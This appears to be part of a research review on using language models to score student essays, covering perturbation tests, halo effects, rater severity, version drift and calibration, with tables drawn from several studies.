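Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) report the main experiment of this kind in *Beyond Agreement*. They compared the rubrics of four international English tests and ELLIPSE, and found three criteria common to all five: conventions and accuracy, complexity of language, and organisation. They then altered 1,100 TOEFL11 essays and 2,568 ELLIPSE essays in eight ways, each aimed at one of these criteria. A program introduced the errors and shuffled the sentences, and GPT-4 Turbo made the corrections and rewrites.

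For each change, they calculated the average difference in score over the $n$ essays:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{score of altered essay } i - \text{score of original essay } i\big)$$

The trained systems were BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, three related models that learned from human scores. The prompted models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 3) received a rubric but no examples. The table gives each model's average change in score on TOEFL11, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its agreement with the human raters on the unaltered essays.

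| Change to the essay | BERT | DeBERTa | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventions and accuracy** | | | | | | |
| Correct all errors | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.64 | +0.92 | +0.58 | +0.64 |
| Misspell 30% of words in half the sentences | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.76 | −0.80 | −0.37 | −0.56 |
| Add subject–verb agreement errors to half the sentences | −0.22 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
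| Swap 30% of words in half the sentences | −1.26 | −1.24 | −0.59 | −0.80 | −0.17 | −0.41 |
| **Complexity of language** | | | | | | |
| Make vocabulary and sentences more complex | +0.42 | +0.33 | +0.27 | +0.66 | +0.57 | +1.19 |
| Make vocabulary and sentences simpler | −0.69 | −0.27 | +0.01 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| **Organisation** | | | | | | |
| Shuffle sentences within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
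| Shuffle sentences across the essay | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.42 | −0.29 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| **QWK with human raters** | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

BERT and DeBERTa agree with the raters far better than the prompted models do, yet shuffling all the sentences in an essay hardly changes the scores they give. RoBERTa's scores drop by only 0.02. On ELLIPSE, neither kind of shuffling lowered any BERT-type model's scores by more than 0.10. On TOEFL11, rounding can't explain this, because Wang and colleagues calculated these models' scores from probabilities, so even a slight change would have been visible.

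The BERT-type models lower an essay's score by more than a point when words are swapped within sentences. They seem to have learned what a good sentence looks like but very little about how sentences should follow one another, and a model can reach high agreement without learning the latter.

The prompted models gave lower scores when the sentences were out of order, and their scores also changed with errors and more complex language. Wang and colleagues conclude that these models follow the rubrics more fully, even though they agree less with the raters. That seems right as a comparison with BERT, but the prompted models still respond only modestly to organisation. Shuffling the whole essay lowers GPT-4 Turbo's score about a third as much as misspelling roughly 15% of the words.

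No human raters scored the altered essays, so it is hard to say whether a third is too little. Some student essays may also be so loosely structured that shuffling does them little harm.

The results for the rewritten essays are harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo produced the simpler and more complex versions from the corrected version of each essay, and their figures seem to be relative to that version. Simplifying shortened the TOEFL11 essays by about one standard deviation, so some of BERT's drop of 0.69 may be due to length. Wang and colleagues assumed that the more complex versions deserved higher scores. In one of their examples, a student's plan to sell shoes becomes "Within this emporium, I intend to offer an array of premium-branded footwear". A teacher who wants natural word choice might well lower the score for that, but Llama 3 70B raised its scores more for such rewriting than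 for correcting every error.

### The effect of examples and fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues also gave the prompted models three scored essays as examples, one strong, one average and one weak. The table shows the effect on QWK.

| Model | TOEFL11, no examples | TOEFL11, three examples | ELLIPSE, no examples | ELLIPSE, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
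| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.50 |

Examples helped the two stronger models on both collections, but made GPT-3.5 slightly worse and greatly worsened the smaller Llama's results on ELLIPSE. Fine-tuning was more dependable. Training GPT-3.5 on 100 scored essays raised its QWK to 0.59 on TOEFL11 and 0.63 on ELLIPSE. With 400 essays for TOEFL11 and 200 for ELLIPSE, its agreement came close to BERT's and almost stopped improving.

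Wang and colleagues report that neither method made the models less responsive to the changes. The evidence on examples comes only from ELLIPSE, because the models that saw TOEFL11 examples returned a level (low, medium or high) instead of a number. GPT-4 Turbo with examples responded to all eight kinds of change on ELLIPSE, while the other models usually missed at least one.

If the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 still responds to sentence order, training on human scores doesn't by itself produce BERT's weakness. The difference may come from what each model could do before that training. But GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on at most 800 essays and BERT on 9,900 from TOEFL11, and longer training might make GPT-3.5 rely more on surface features too.

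### Whether one trait's score moves alone

All of these results are for overall scores. Wang and colleagues asked each model for a single number, and an overall score should fall when any part of the writing gets worse. A trait score should fall only when that trait does. Testing this means applying each change separately and recording every trait score:

| Change to the essay | Content | Organisation | Word choice | Conventions |
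|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspell common words | Same | Same | Same | Lower |
| Shuffle the sentences | Same | Lower | Same | Same |
| Replace precise words with vague ones | Same | Same | Lower | Same |
| Replace evidence with filler of equal length | Lower | Same | Same | Same |
| Paraphrase without changing the quality | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Such a test could reveal a halo effect directly. Suppose a model gives the school-bus passage a 3 for organisation, then a 5 after someone corrects the spelling. The structure is the same in both versions, so the misspellings must have lowered the organisation score.

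A few cells in the table are too strict, because altering one trait can affect others. Vague words can blur an argument, and a shuffled essay may contain pronouns that no longer refer to anything. Content is especially hard to isolate, and Wang and colleagues left it out because changing what an essay is about always changes its language. New human raters should score the altered essays, with each rater seeing only one version, to show how much change in the other traits' scores is reasonable.

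No published experiment seems to have run the full test on student essays. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has the closest design, but it used summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables. The researchers made 18 kinds of change to 1,000 texts, each intended to damage one aspect of quality, such as grammar or coherence. Human annotators checked which scores each change ought to affect. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both confused the aspects, lowering scores that should have stayed the same. In a preliminary study of summaries, GPT-3.5's scores for different aspects were also more strongly correlated with each other than the human scores were. The texts were much shorter than most essays, and the models are old, so newer ones might separate essay traits better.

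A model can also keep unrelated scores steady by not reacting to anything. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) describes tests in which a model reviewed altered research papers. Damaging a paper's soundness lowered its soundness score by less than 0.01 points on a four-point scale, and its overall score by 0.07 points on a ten-point scale. The other trait scores barely moved either, but that is no achievement when the targeted score doesn't fall. The study therefore used one statistical test for changes that should happen and another, called an equivalence test, for scores that should stay the same. An equivalence test sets a margin, such as a quarter of a point, and checks whether the average change is reliably smaller than that. (A merely non-significant change proves little, because a small sample can hide a large effect.)

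The paraphrase in the last row of the table matters because models sometimes respond to harmless edits. *Compared to What?* (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical cases changed a model's answers about as often as paraphrasing a sentence did. Averaging over many essays removes random changes of this sort, but not systematic ones. GPT-4 Turbo's phrasing might raise scores whatever instructions it follows, so Wang and colleagues' results for correction and rewriting would be more convincing with a harmless GPT-4 paraphrase for comparison.

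### Separate comments and internal signals

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write separate comments on organisation, language use and conventions for 200 ELLIPSE essays and an altered version of each. Three linguistics students then compared each pair of comments without seeing the essays. For an essay with added misspellings, for instance, they chose which comments pointed out more spelling errors or answered that the two were similar.

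| Change to the essay | Pairs identified correctly |
|---|---|
| More complex language | 100% |
| Swapped words | 80% |
| Corrected errors | 72% |
| Misspellings | 68% |
| Agreement errors | 48% |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | 40% |
| Simpler language | 32% |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | 20% |

The students could identify only five of the 25 fully shuffled essays from the comments. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original essays already had organisational problems, so GPT-4 Turbo criticised the organisation of both versions. A student who received such comments would struggle to tell whether a revision had improved the structure.

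One published pair of comments from GPT-4 Turbo looks like a halo effect. The model wrote that an essay about parks "begins with a clear topic sentence". After a program added misspellings and changed nothing else, the model's comment on organisation said that the introduction "lacks a clear thesis statement". One pair proves little, particularly since the misspellings made parts of the essay hard to read. Comparing trait scores for hundreds of essays with and without added misspellings would be a good test.

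Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for separate traits inside the models. They took 26 strong answers from BESTEP, an English test for university students in Taiwan, and had Llama 3.3 70B make each one worse on a single criterion at a time, such as grammar or cohesion. This gave 104 altered versions. Two trained raters, who knew that only one criterion had been targeted, named the right one every time. The experiment then had three steps:

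1. Record a model's internal activity as it reads the original and altered answers. The average difference for grammar gives a pattern that represents better grammar.
2. Add this pattern to the model's activity while it scores an answer with damaged grammar, and measure how much the score rises.
3. Repeat this with the pattern for another criterion, such as vocabulary, and compare the two increases.

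Across 25 small models, the matching pattern raised scores by only 0.007 points more than a mismatched one, or about 2% of its effect. The advantage was no larger in relative terms for the seven models that agreed most closely with human raters. On the longer writing tasks, the patterns for different criteria were partly distinct, so the models held some separate information about the criteria. Huang and colleagues conclude that the criteria don't work as independent controls.

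Their outcome was an overall score, though, so the result is weaker evidence of halo than it first appears. Suppose a scorer judges grammar and vocabulary separately and adds the results. Making the vocabulary seem better would raise the total just as effectively as repairing the grammar, until vocabulary reached the top of its scale. The models were also base models, not trained to follow instructions, and none had more than about 10 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues say that cleaner changes to the essays are needed, because errors on one criterion can show up in another.

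### Fluent but empty answers

An essay can read smoothly but have little substance, and a model that rewards polish would score its content too high. The best recent test of this, Walsh and Ivan's *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (2026), comes from outside writing assessment. It examined a system that scores short answers about handling difficult situations at work or college. GPT-5-series models identify relevant behaviour in the answer, such as suggesting a compromise, and a regression trained on human ratings converts the findings into a score from 1 to 5. The designers did not want writing quality to affect the score.

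Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers, which had an average score of 3.11:

| Change to the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 |
| Add a sentence restating the scenario | 3.12 |
| Add a stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 |
| Alter 30% of the characters | 2.98 |
| Alter 40% of the characters | 2.24 |
| Rewrite in much simpler language | 3.00 |
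| Match the answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Match the answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

Padding an answer with the scenario made it 77% longer without raising the score. Repeating the answer lowered the score, whereas an earlier system had raised scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale for the same repetition. Spelling errors barely affected the score until the text was close to unreadable. A scoring system based on language models can therefore score content while largely ignoring spelling and length, as a content score should.

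A general model asked for six trait scores might not do as well, since this system had separate features for each skill and was trained on more than 26,000 human-scored answers. The answers averaged only 54 words, and none of the changes affected their organisation. The stock sentence raised scores slightly, and an answer to the wrong question still got 2.38 if it showed the right skill. Both authors work for the company that runs the test, so an independent replication would be useful.

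### Short essays and minor errors

In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) left the essays unaltered and looked for features that go with disagreement between models and human raters. They tested six GPT and Llama models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, on ASAP tasks 1 and 7 and the undergraduate essays in DREsS. They report that the models overrate short, underdeveloped essays and are too strict about minor errors in longer, well-developed ones.

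Among the essays on which model and rater differed most, the weak ones were often easy to read but offered little support for their claims. Models gave them credit for addressing the question. Every essay with the top human score contained at least one error that an automatic checker could detect, usually in spelling. The models' feedback mentioned such errors, and the models scored these essays lower than the raters had.

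This explanation is plausible, but scale compression alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose raters give a short essay a 2 and a long one a 6, and a model halves every score's distance from 4. It will give the essays a 3 and a 5, overrating the short one and underrating the long one, even if it doesn't use length or spelling to score them. Mathew and colleagues found compression in all three sets of essays, so the pattern doesn't show that errors caused the lower scores.

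Mathew and colleagues also tried telling the models the student's grade level. The models that Kucia and colleagues tested may have scored grammar and conventions harshly because they had no information about the writers' age. If that were the main reason, adding the grade level should have helped considerably. Any gains were modest and varied between models and essay collections, though Mathew and colleagues measured agreement on overall scores and not on conventions.

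Mathew and colleagues also counted the praise and criticism of each trait in the models' written feedback on task 7, and trained a separate program to predict each model's overall score from the counts. Criticism of conventions was the most useful predictor for GPT-3.5, and praise of ideas for GPT-4.1. For GPT-5 mini, criticism of style and praise of ideas were about equally useful. The models' scores and comments were generally consistent with each other. But they would also be consistent if a model formed a general impression first and then wrote comments to match it, so the counts can't be used to tell which trait determined the score.

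Mathew and colleagues acknowledge that existing datasets can't show whether raters really forgive small errors in a well-developed essay. Researchers could test this by correcting the errors in essays with top scores for content, then having the models and a new group of raters score both versions on every trait. If correction raised the models' conventions scores more than the raters', the models would be stricter about errors. If it also raised the models' content scores but not the raters', the models would have been marking down content for unrelated errors.

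## Audits that treat language models as raters

Testing agencies check how often human raters agree with colleagues, but they also estimate how severe each rater is, how consistent the scores are, and whether a general impression affects scores that should be separate. Researchers have started to run the same checks on language models. In an early example, Yamashita (2024) analysed GPT-4's essay scores with a Rasch model and found them extremely consistent. Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026) report in *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text* that such audits are still less common than simple comparisons with human scores. Most results from these audits concern total or overall scores, and only a few cover single traits.

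### Separating severity from quality

Suppose rater A gives essay 1 a 4 and essay 2 a 3, while rater B gives essay 2 a 2 and essay 3 a 3. B scored essay 2, the only essay both raters scored, a point lower than A did. If B is always a point lower, A would have given essay 3 a 4, so essays 1 and 3 are equally good even though essay 1 received a higher score.

Many-facet Rasch measurement applies this reasoning to all raters, essays and traits at once. A facet is anything that can raise or lower a score. The model adds the difficulty of the trait to the Rasch formula that Bannò and colleagues used for the 80 human raters:

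$$\ln\frac{P(\text{score } k)}{P(\text{score } k-1)} = \theta_n - \lambda_j - \delta_d - \tau_k$$

The new term, $\delta_d$, is how hard it is to score well on trait $d$. As before, $\theta_n$ stands for quality, $\lambda_j$ for the rater's severity and $\tau_k$ for the difficulty of each step up the scale. One common way to fit the model works like this:

1. The program starts with a guess for every essay, rater and trait.
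2. It calculates the score that these guesses predict for each rating.
3. If a rater's scores add up to less than predicted, it raises that rater's severity. It adjusts the essays and traits in the same way.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the predicted and actual totals match.

The results are in logits, the units on the left of the formula. If one rater is 0.7 logits harsher than another, an essay's odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring scores are about half as high with the harsher rater.

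The formula gives each rater a single severity, so it can't describe a rater who is harsh only on strong essays. If all traits go into one analysis, it also gives each essay a single level of quality. An essay with good organisation and poor spelling, like the school-bus passage, will then fit badly no matter who scores it. *Rating the Raters* (2026), which applies the method to ratings of hate speech, recommends treating poor fit as information about the raters or the trait instead of changing the model until it fits.

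### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory starts from the spread of the scores and estimates how much each source contributes. If several models score the same essays several times, the variance of a single score is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{score}} = \sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{model}\times\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repetition}}$$

The variation in scores can be divided into four parts: differences between essays that all the models recognise, differences in severity between models, differences in how the models rank the essays, and differences in the score one model gives the same essay on separate runs. An analyst can then calculate how much more dependable the scores would become with more models or more repetitions.

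The largest study of this kind is *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), in which an independent researcher tested 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. ENEM essays are scored out of 1,000, with 0 to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five competencies: formal written Portuguese, understanding of the task, selection and organisation of arguments, cohesion, and a proposed solution to the problem. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 ASAP essays, 350 from each of tasks 1, 2, 7 and 8. Each model scored each of its essays three times at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

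For the ENEM totals, the variance divides up like this:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same writing task | 56.7% |
| Differences between writing tasks | 3.5% |
| Severity of the model | 16.7% |
| Models differing in severity from task to task | 1.0% |
| Models ranking essays differently | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same model | 7.8% |

The choice of model affects a score far more than chance variation between runs does. By these figures, the essays themselves account for 60% of the variance in a single score from a randomly chosen model. Averaging three runs of that model raises the share only to 63%, while averaging one run from each of three models raises it to 82%. The average can still be inaccurate, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share. In the study of British universities by Corsi and colleagues, three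 models often erred in the same direction.

### Severity in total scores

The table compares each model's ENEM totals with human totals. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the error that would remain if the average difference between model and human totals were zero. QWK is an average over the five competencies.

| Model | Average difference | Correlation | QWK | Typical error | Error without the average difference |
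|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 183 | 180 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 167 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 204 | 160 |
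| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 210 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 243 | 153 |

The correlations are all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model scores essays an average of 219 points higher than the most severe one. That is about 44 points per competency, or slightly more than one full step. A school that chose a model by correlation alone would not know how harshly the model scores.

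Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the largest error before correction and the smallest after it. Llama 3.3 has the largest errors on individual essays, though it looks fairly accurate at first because its average score is close to the human one. The human totals have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average score would produce an error of about 180. The best corrected model's error is only about 15% lower.

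Part of the problem is the human scores, which come from websites where students submit practice essays. Each essay has only one set of scores, from an unnamed evaluator. Sunkavalli therefore treats these scores as a way to set the scale's zero point, and notes that the 219-point gap between models doesn't depend on them.

ASAP has scores from two trained raters, whose averages differ by no more than 1% of the scale on any of the four tasks. The gap between the most lenient and most severe model is 15% to 33% of the scale. The standard deviation of severity, which is a fairer way to compare 11 models with two people, is 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the raters. All 11 models were more severe than the raters on all four tasks. On task 1, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about two points below the raters on the six-point scale.

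A model's severity in one setting poorly predicts its severity in another. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient model on the Brazilian ENEM essays, but on ASAP its scores were too low by 19% of the scale on average. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the order of the models from lenient to severe (a Kendall's tau of 0.89), while rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56). Severity also moved by up to 0.8 standard deviations, in different directions for different models, when the models gave the ENEM essays one overall score instead of five competency scores.

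Severity can also depend on the quality of the essay. On ENEM, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, a pattern called scale compression. Part of this is a statistical artefact. An essay can have a low human score because its rater was unusually harsh, and any other scorer will then tend to rate it higher. Sunkavalli avoided this problem on ASAP by sorting the essays by one rater's scores and measuring the models' errors against the other's. Compression remained on tasks 1 and 7 for all 11 models, but it disappeared on task 2 and reversed on task 8, the long narrative. Studies that measure compression against a single set of human scores can therefore overstate it.

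*Judging the Judges*, a conference abstract from April 2026, reports that a language model was as severe overall as a human expert in scoring an English language arts test.

### Repeated scoring

To measure repeatability, Sunkavalli calculated what share of the variance in a model's scores comes from real differences between essays when the model scores each essay $k$ times:

$$\phi(k) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{essay}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repetition}}/k}$$

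Nine of the 12 models reached 0.80, a common standard for reliability, with a single run. The other three needed two runs. Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature setting, and one model gave identical scores every time at a temperature of 0. Changing the temperature moved severity by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

Consistent scores can still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical error of 243 points is based on the average of three runs. If its scores vary between runs about as much as the average model's, averaging an unlimited number of runs would reduce the error only to about 242, because nearly all of the error is the same in every run.

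On ASAP, there is a natural standard for accuracy, which is the typical difference between the two human raters. The best model for each task, again averaged over three runs, compares with it as follows:

| ASAP task | Best model's typical error | Typical difference between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2.63 | 2.74 |

Task 8 is the only task on which a model comes closer to the human scores than a second rater does, and the margin is small. The tasks have different scales, so the rows can't be compared with each other. Choosing the best of 11 models after seeing the results also makes the models look slightly better than they are.

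### New versions of a model

Human raters' severity can drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, so testing programmes monitor it. A language model's severity can change abruptly when the company replaces it with a new version. All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested on the ENEM essays shifted the average total by more than chance could explain:

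| Change | Shift in average score | QWK before | QWK after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Severity does not change in a consistent direction from one version to the next, even within one model family. Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two essays, its students' scores would drop by 133 points even if they wrote just as well.

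QWK, the measure of agreement, clearly moved in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected severity to change while agreement stayed the same. Watching QWK could therefore reveal a new version, but rescoring a fixed set of essays is more efficient and also gives the size of the shift. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift in Opus needed about 100.

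These tests used models hosted on Amazon's platform, so some of the changes could come from how the platform runs a model rather than from the model itself. The difference would matter little to a school that uses the same platform. Providers can also end access without much notice. Claude Sonnet 4 has no ASAP results because the provider cut off access to it partway through the study.

### Calibration on anchor essays

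Anchor essays are human-scored essays that a school or testing agency uses to adjust a model's scores. Kucia and colleagues had recommended using them to correct the average error on ELLIPSE, and Sunkavalli tested how well this method works on essays outside the anchor set. The figures are averages across all 12 models on the ENEM totals.

| Adjustment | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
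| None | – | 191 |
| Add or subtract a constant | 10 | 167 |
| Add or subtract a constant | 30 | 162 |
| Add or subtract a constant | 100 | 160 |
| Linear, which also changes the spread | 100 | 154 |
| Matching percentiles | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays are enough to get most of the benefit of a constant correction. The linear adjustment may be slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Percentile matching fits the quirks of the anchor essays too closely. Most of the error remains with every method, because calibration can't fix the order when a model ranks essays wrongly.

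The remaining errors matter if a score decides whether someone passes. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. After a constant correction based on 100 anchor essays, it still misclassified 26%, wrongly failing 10% and wrongly passing 16%. On ASAP task 1, where the pass mark was 4 out of 6, the typical model without calibration wrongly failed 66% of the essays, judged by the second rater's scores. The first rater wrongly failed 4% by the same standard.

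Sunkavalli calibrated only totals, and a 133-point shift from a new version might not be spread evenly over the five competencies.

### Severity on single traits

A model that matches human raters overall can still be too lenient on some traits and too harsh on others. In *The potential advantages of using an LLM-based chatbot for automated writing evaluation*, Kim, Lee and Shin (2025) had a chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo score 465 very short stories by Korean high school students learning English. Two teachers had already scored them. In the Rasch analysis, the chatbot's overall severity was −0.17 logits, almost the same as the first teacher's −0.14, while the second teacher was harsher, at +0.31.

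The averages for each trait, on a five-point scale, are less alike:

| Trait | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 2.62 | 2.61 | 2.80 |
| Organisation | 2.21 | 2.27 | 2.43 |
| Language use | 2.46 | 2.13 | 2.08 |

The chatbot was about 0.2 points more lenient than the teachers' average on content and organisation. It was 0.2 points harsher on language use, even though it was told not to deduct points for minor grammatical errors in an essay that was easy to understand. These differences are small, and its scores correlated with each teacher's about as well as the teachers' scores did with each other (0.87 to 0.91, compared with 0.85 to 0.88). Correlations this high are easier to get when the essays vary a lot in quality, as these did.

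*Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Jiao, Song and Lee, 2025) reports larger differences. Thirty American college students each wrote two stories and two emails for tasks from the AP Chinese exam, which high school students take for college credit. Two official raters and ten models scored the texts from 0 to 6 on task completion, delivery and language use. Task completion is the closest to content and organisation. Delivery in written answers mainly means suitable register, and language use covers vocabulary and grammar.

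Jiao and colleagues ran a separate Rasch analysis for each trait. In the table, severity is given in logits relative to the average of the two human raters, and QWK is averaged over the four tasks and both raters.

| Model | Severity: task completion | Severity: delivery | Severity: language use | QWK: task completion | QWK: delivery | QWK: language use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
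| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| *The two human raters with each other* | – | – | – | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

GPT-4o scores task completion almost as generously as the human raters, but its language use scores are about 0.75 points lower than theirs, and its QWK falls from 0.70 to 0.44. DeepSeek V3 has a similar profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is closest to the raters on delivery and about half a logit harsher on the other two traits. o1 is about equally harsh on all three. One severity correction for all traits would suit o1, but it would leave GPT-4o too lenient on task completion and too severe on language use.

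These models are old, and the sample of 30 students is the minimum for this kind of analysis. The data also seem to contain a mistake, because o1 and DeepSeek V3 have identical averages and QWK values for language use on the second email task, and so do the two Gemini models. DeepSeek V3 is just as severe on the other three tasks, so the main finding doesn't depend on that one. One of the two human raters also chose the sample answers in the models' instructions, which may have brought the models closer to that rater's standard.

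### Consistency on single traits

Seven of those models also appear in a generalizability study by the same researchers, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025), which analysed how consistently the models and the two human raters ranked the students. With two raters and two tasks of each kind, the overall scores had a reliability of 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for models.

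They also published the variances for each trait. From these it is possible to work out the expected correlation between two raters who score the same task:

| Score | Stories: two humans | Stories: two models | Emails: two humans | Emails: two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Task completion | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Delivery | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
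| Language use | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

On every trait, two models agree with each other less than two people do. The gap is largest for delivery and language use in the emails and for language use in the stories, though with so few students the differences between traits are uncertain. The "raters" here are seven different models, each scoring once, so the table shows how much a student's trait score depends on which model the school uses, not how repeatable any one model's scores are.

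Replacing one of three models with a human rater made the overall scores more reliable. Adding models did not always help. For the emails, scores from one human and two models were less reliable than scores from one human and one model, because the two models made up two thirds of the average.

How well a student used language relative to classmates also varied from task to task, nearly as much as language use varied between students overall. Based on the variances in the human raters' scores, a single essay scored by a perfectly consistent rater would measure a student's language use with a reliability of only about 0.5. A teacher who wants to know whether a student has a lasting weakness in grammar therefore needs several pieces of writing, however good the scoring is.

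### Halo

Sunkavalli measured halo by looking at what the Rasch model fails to predict. The method has three steps:

1. Predict the score for each competency from the essay's quality, the model's severity and the competency's difficulty.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual score.
3. Correlate these differences between competencies, across all the essays.

If a model that scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to do so on argument and cohesion, these deviations are positively correlated. This could be a halo effect, or the model's scores could reflect merit in the whole essay that the other raters miss.

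In the planned comparison, the models' halo on ENEM averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The human raters' halo on the ASAP trait scores was 0.00 to 0.07 for task 7 and 0.26 for task 8. The models therefore seemed to be at or above the human level, although the models and the human raters had scored different essays, in different languages, on different traits.

Sunkavalli then had 11 models score the ASAP traits and analysed them together with the human raters:

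| ASAP task | Models, range | Models, median | Human rater 1 | Human rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

This reverses the result. No model has more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either task, and most have less than both.

The human raters' figures rose sharply between the two analyses, although their scores were the same. This is probably because the second analysis included 11 models and only two people, so the estimated quality of each essay mostly reflected the models' scores. If a human rater scored an essay higher than the models did, all of that rater's trait scores would be higher than predicted, and the method would count this as halo. The first analysis was biased in the opposite direction, because it compared the two human raters only with each other. Sunkavalli considers the question open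 and adds that the second analysis was done only after the first result was known. A fairer test would estimate each essay's quality from a separate group of human raters.

Asking for each score separately seems to reduce halo in models. When six of the cheaper models rescored 125 ENEM essays with one request for each competency, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases in five of the six. This method takes five requests per essay instead of one.

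Lower halo doesn't necessarily mean better trait scores. When a single request produces all five scores, a chance error in the model's general impression can affect them all. Separate requests have separate chance errors, which would lower the correlation between traits even if the model were no better at telling grammar from argument. Sunkavalli gives no agreement figures for single competencies, so it isn't clear whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones. Huynh and colleagues measured agreement with human scores for each trait on ASAP++, where separate requests improved Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on most traits but had mixed effects on GPT-4o's.

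## Whether trait scores identify a student's strengths and weaknesses

A student who gets separate scores for organisation, word choice and conventions will probably treat the lowest as the one to practise. But most studies test whether a model ranks different students on a single trait, such as organisation, in the same order as human raters do. A model can do this well and still be wrong about which trait is a particular student's weakest.

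### Overall scores in place of trait scores

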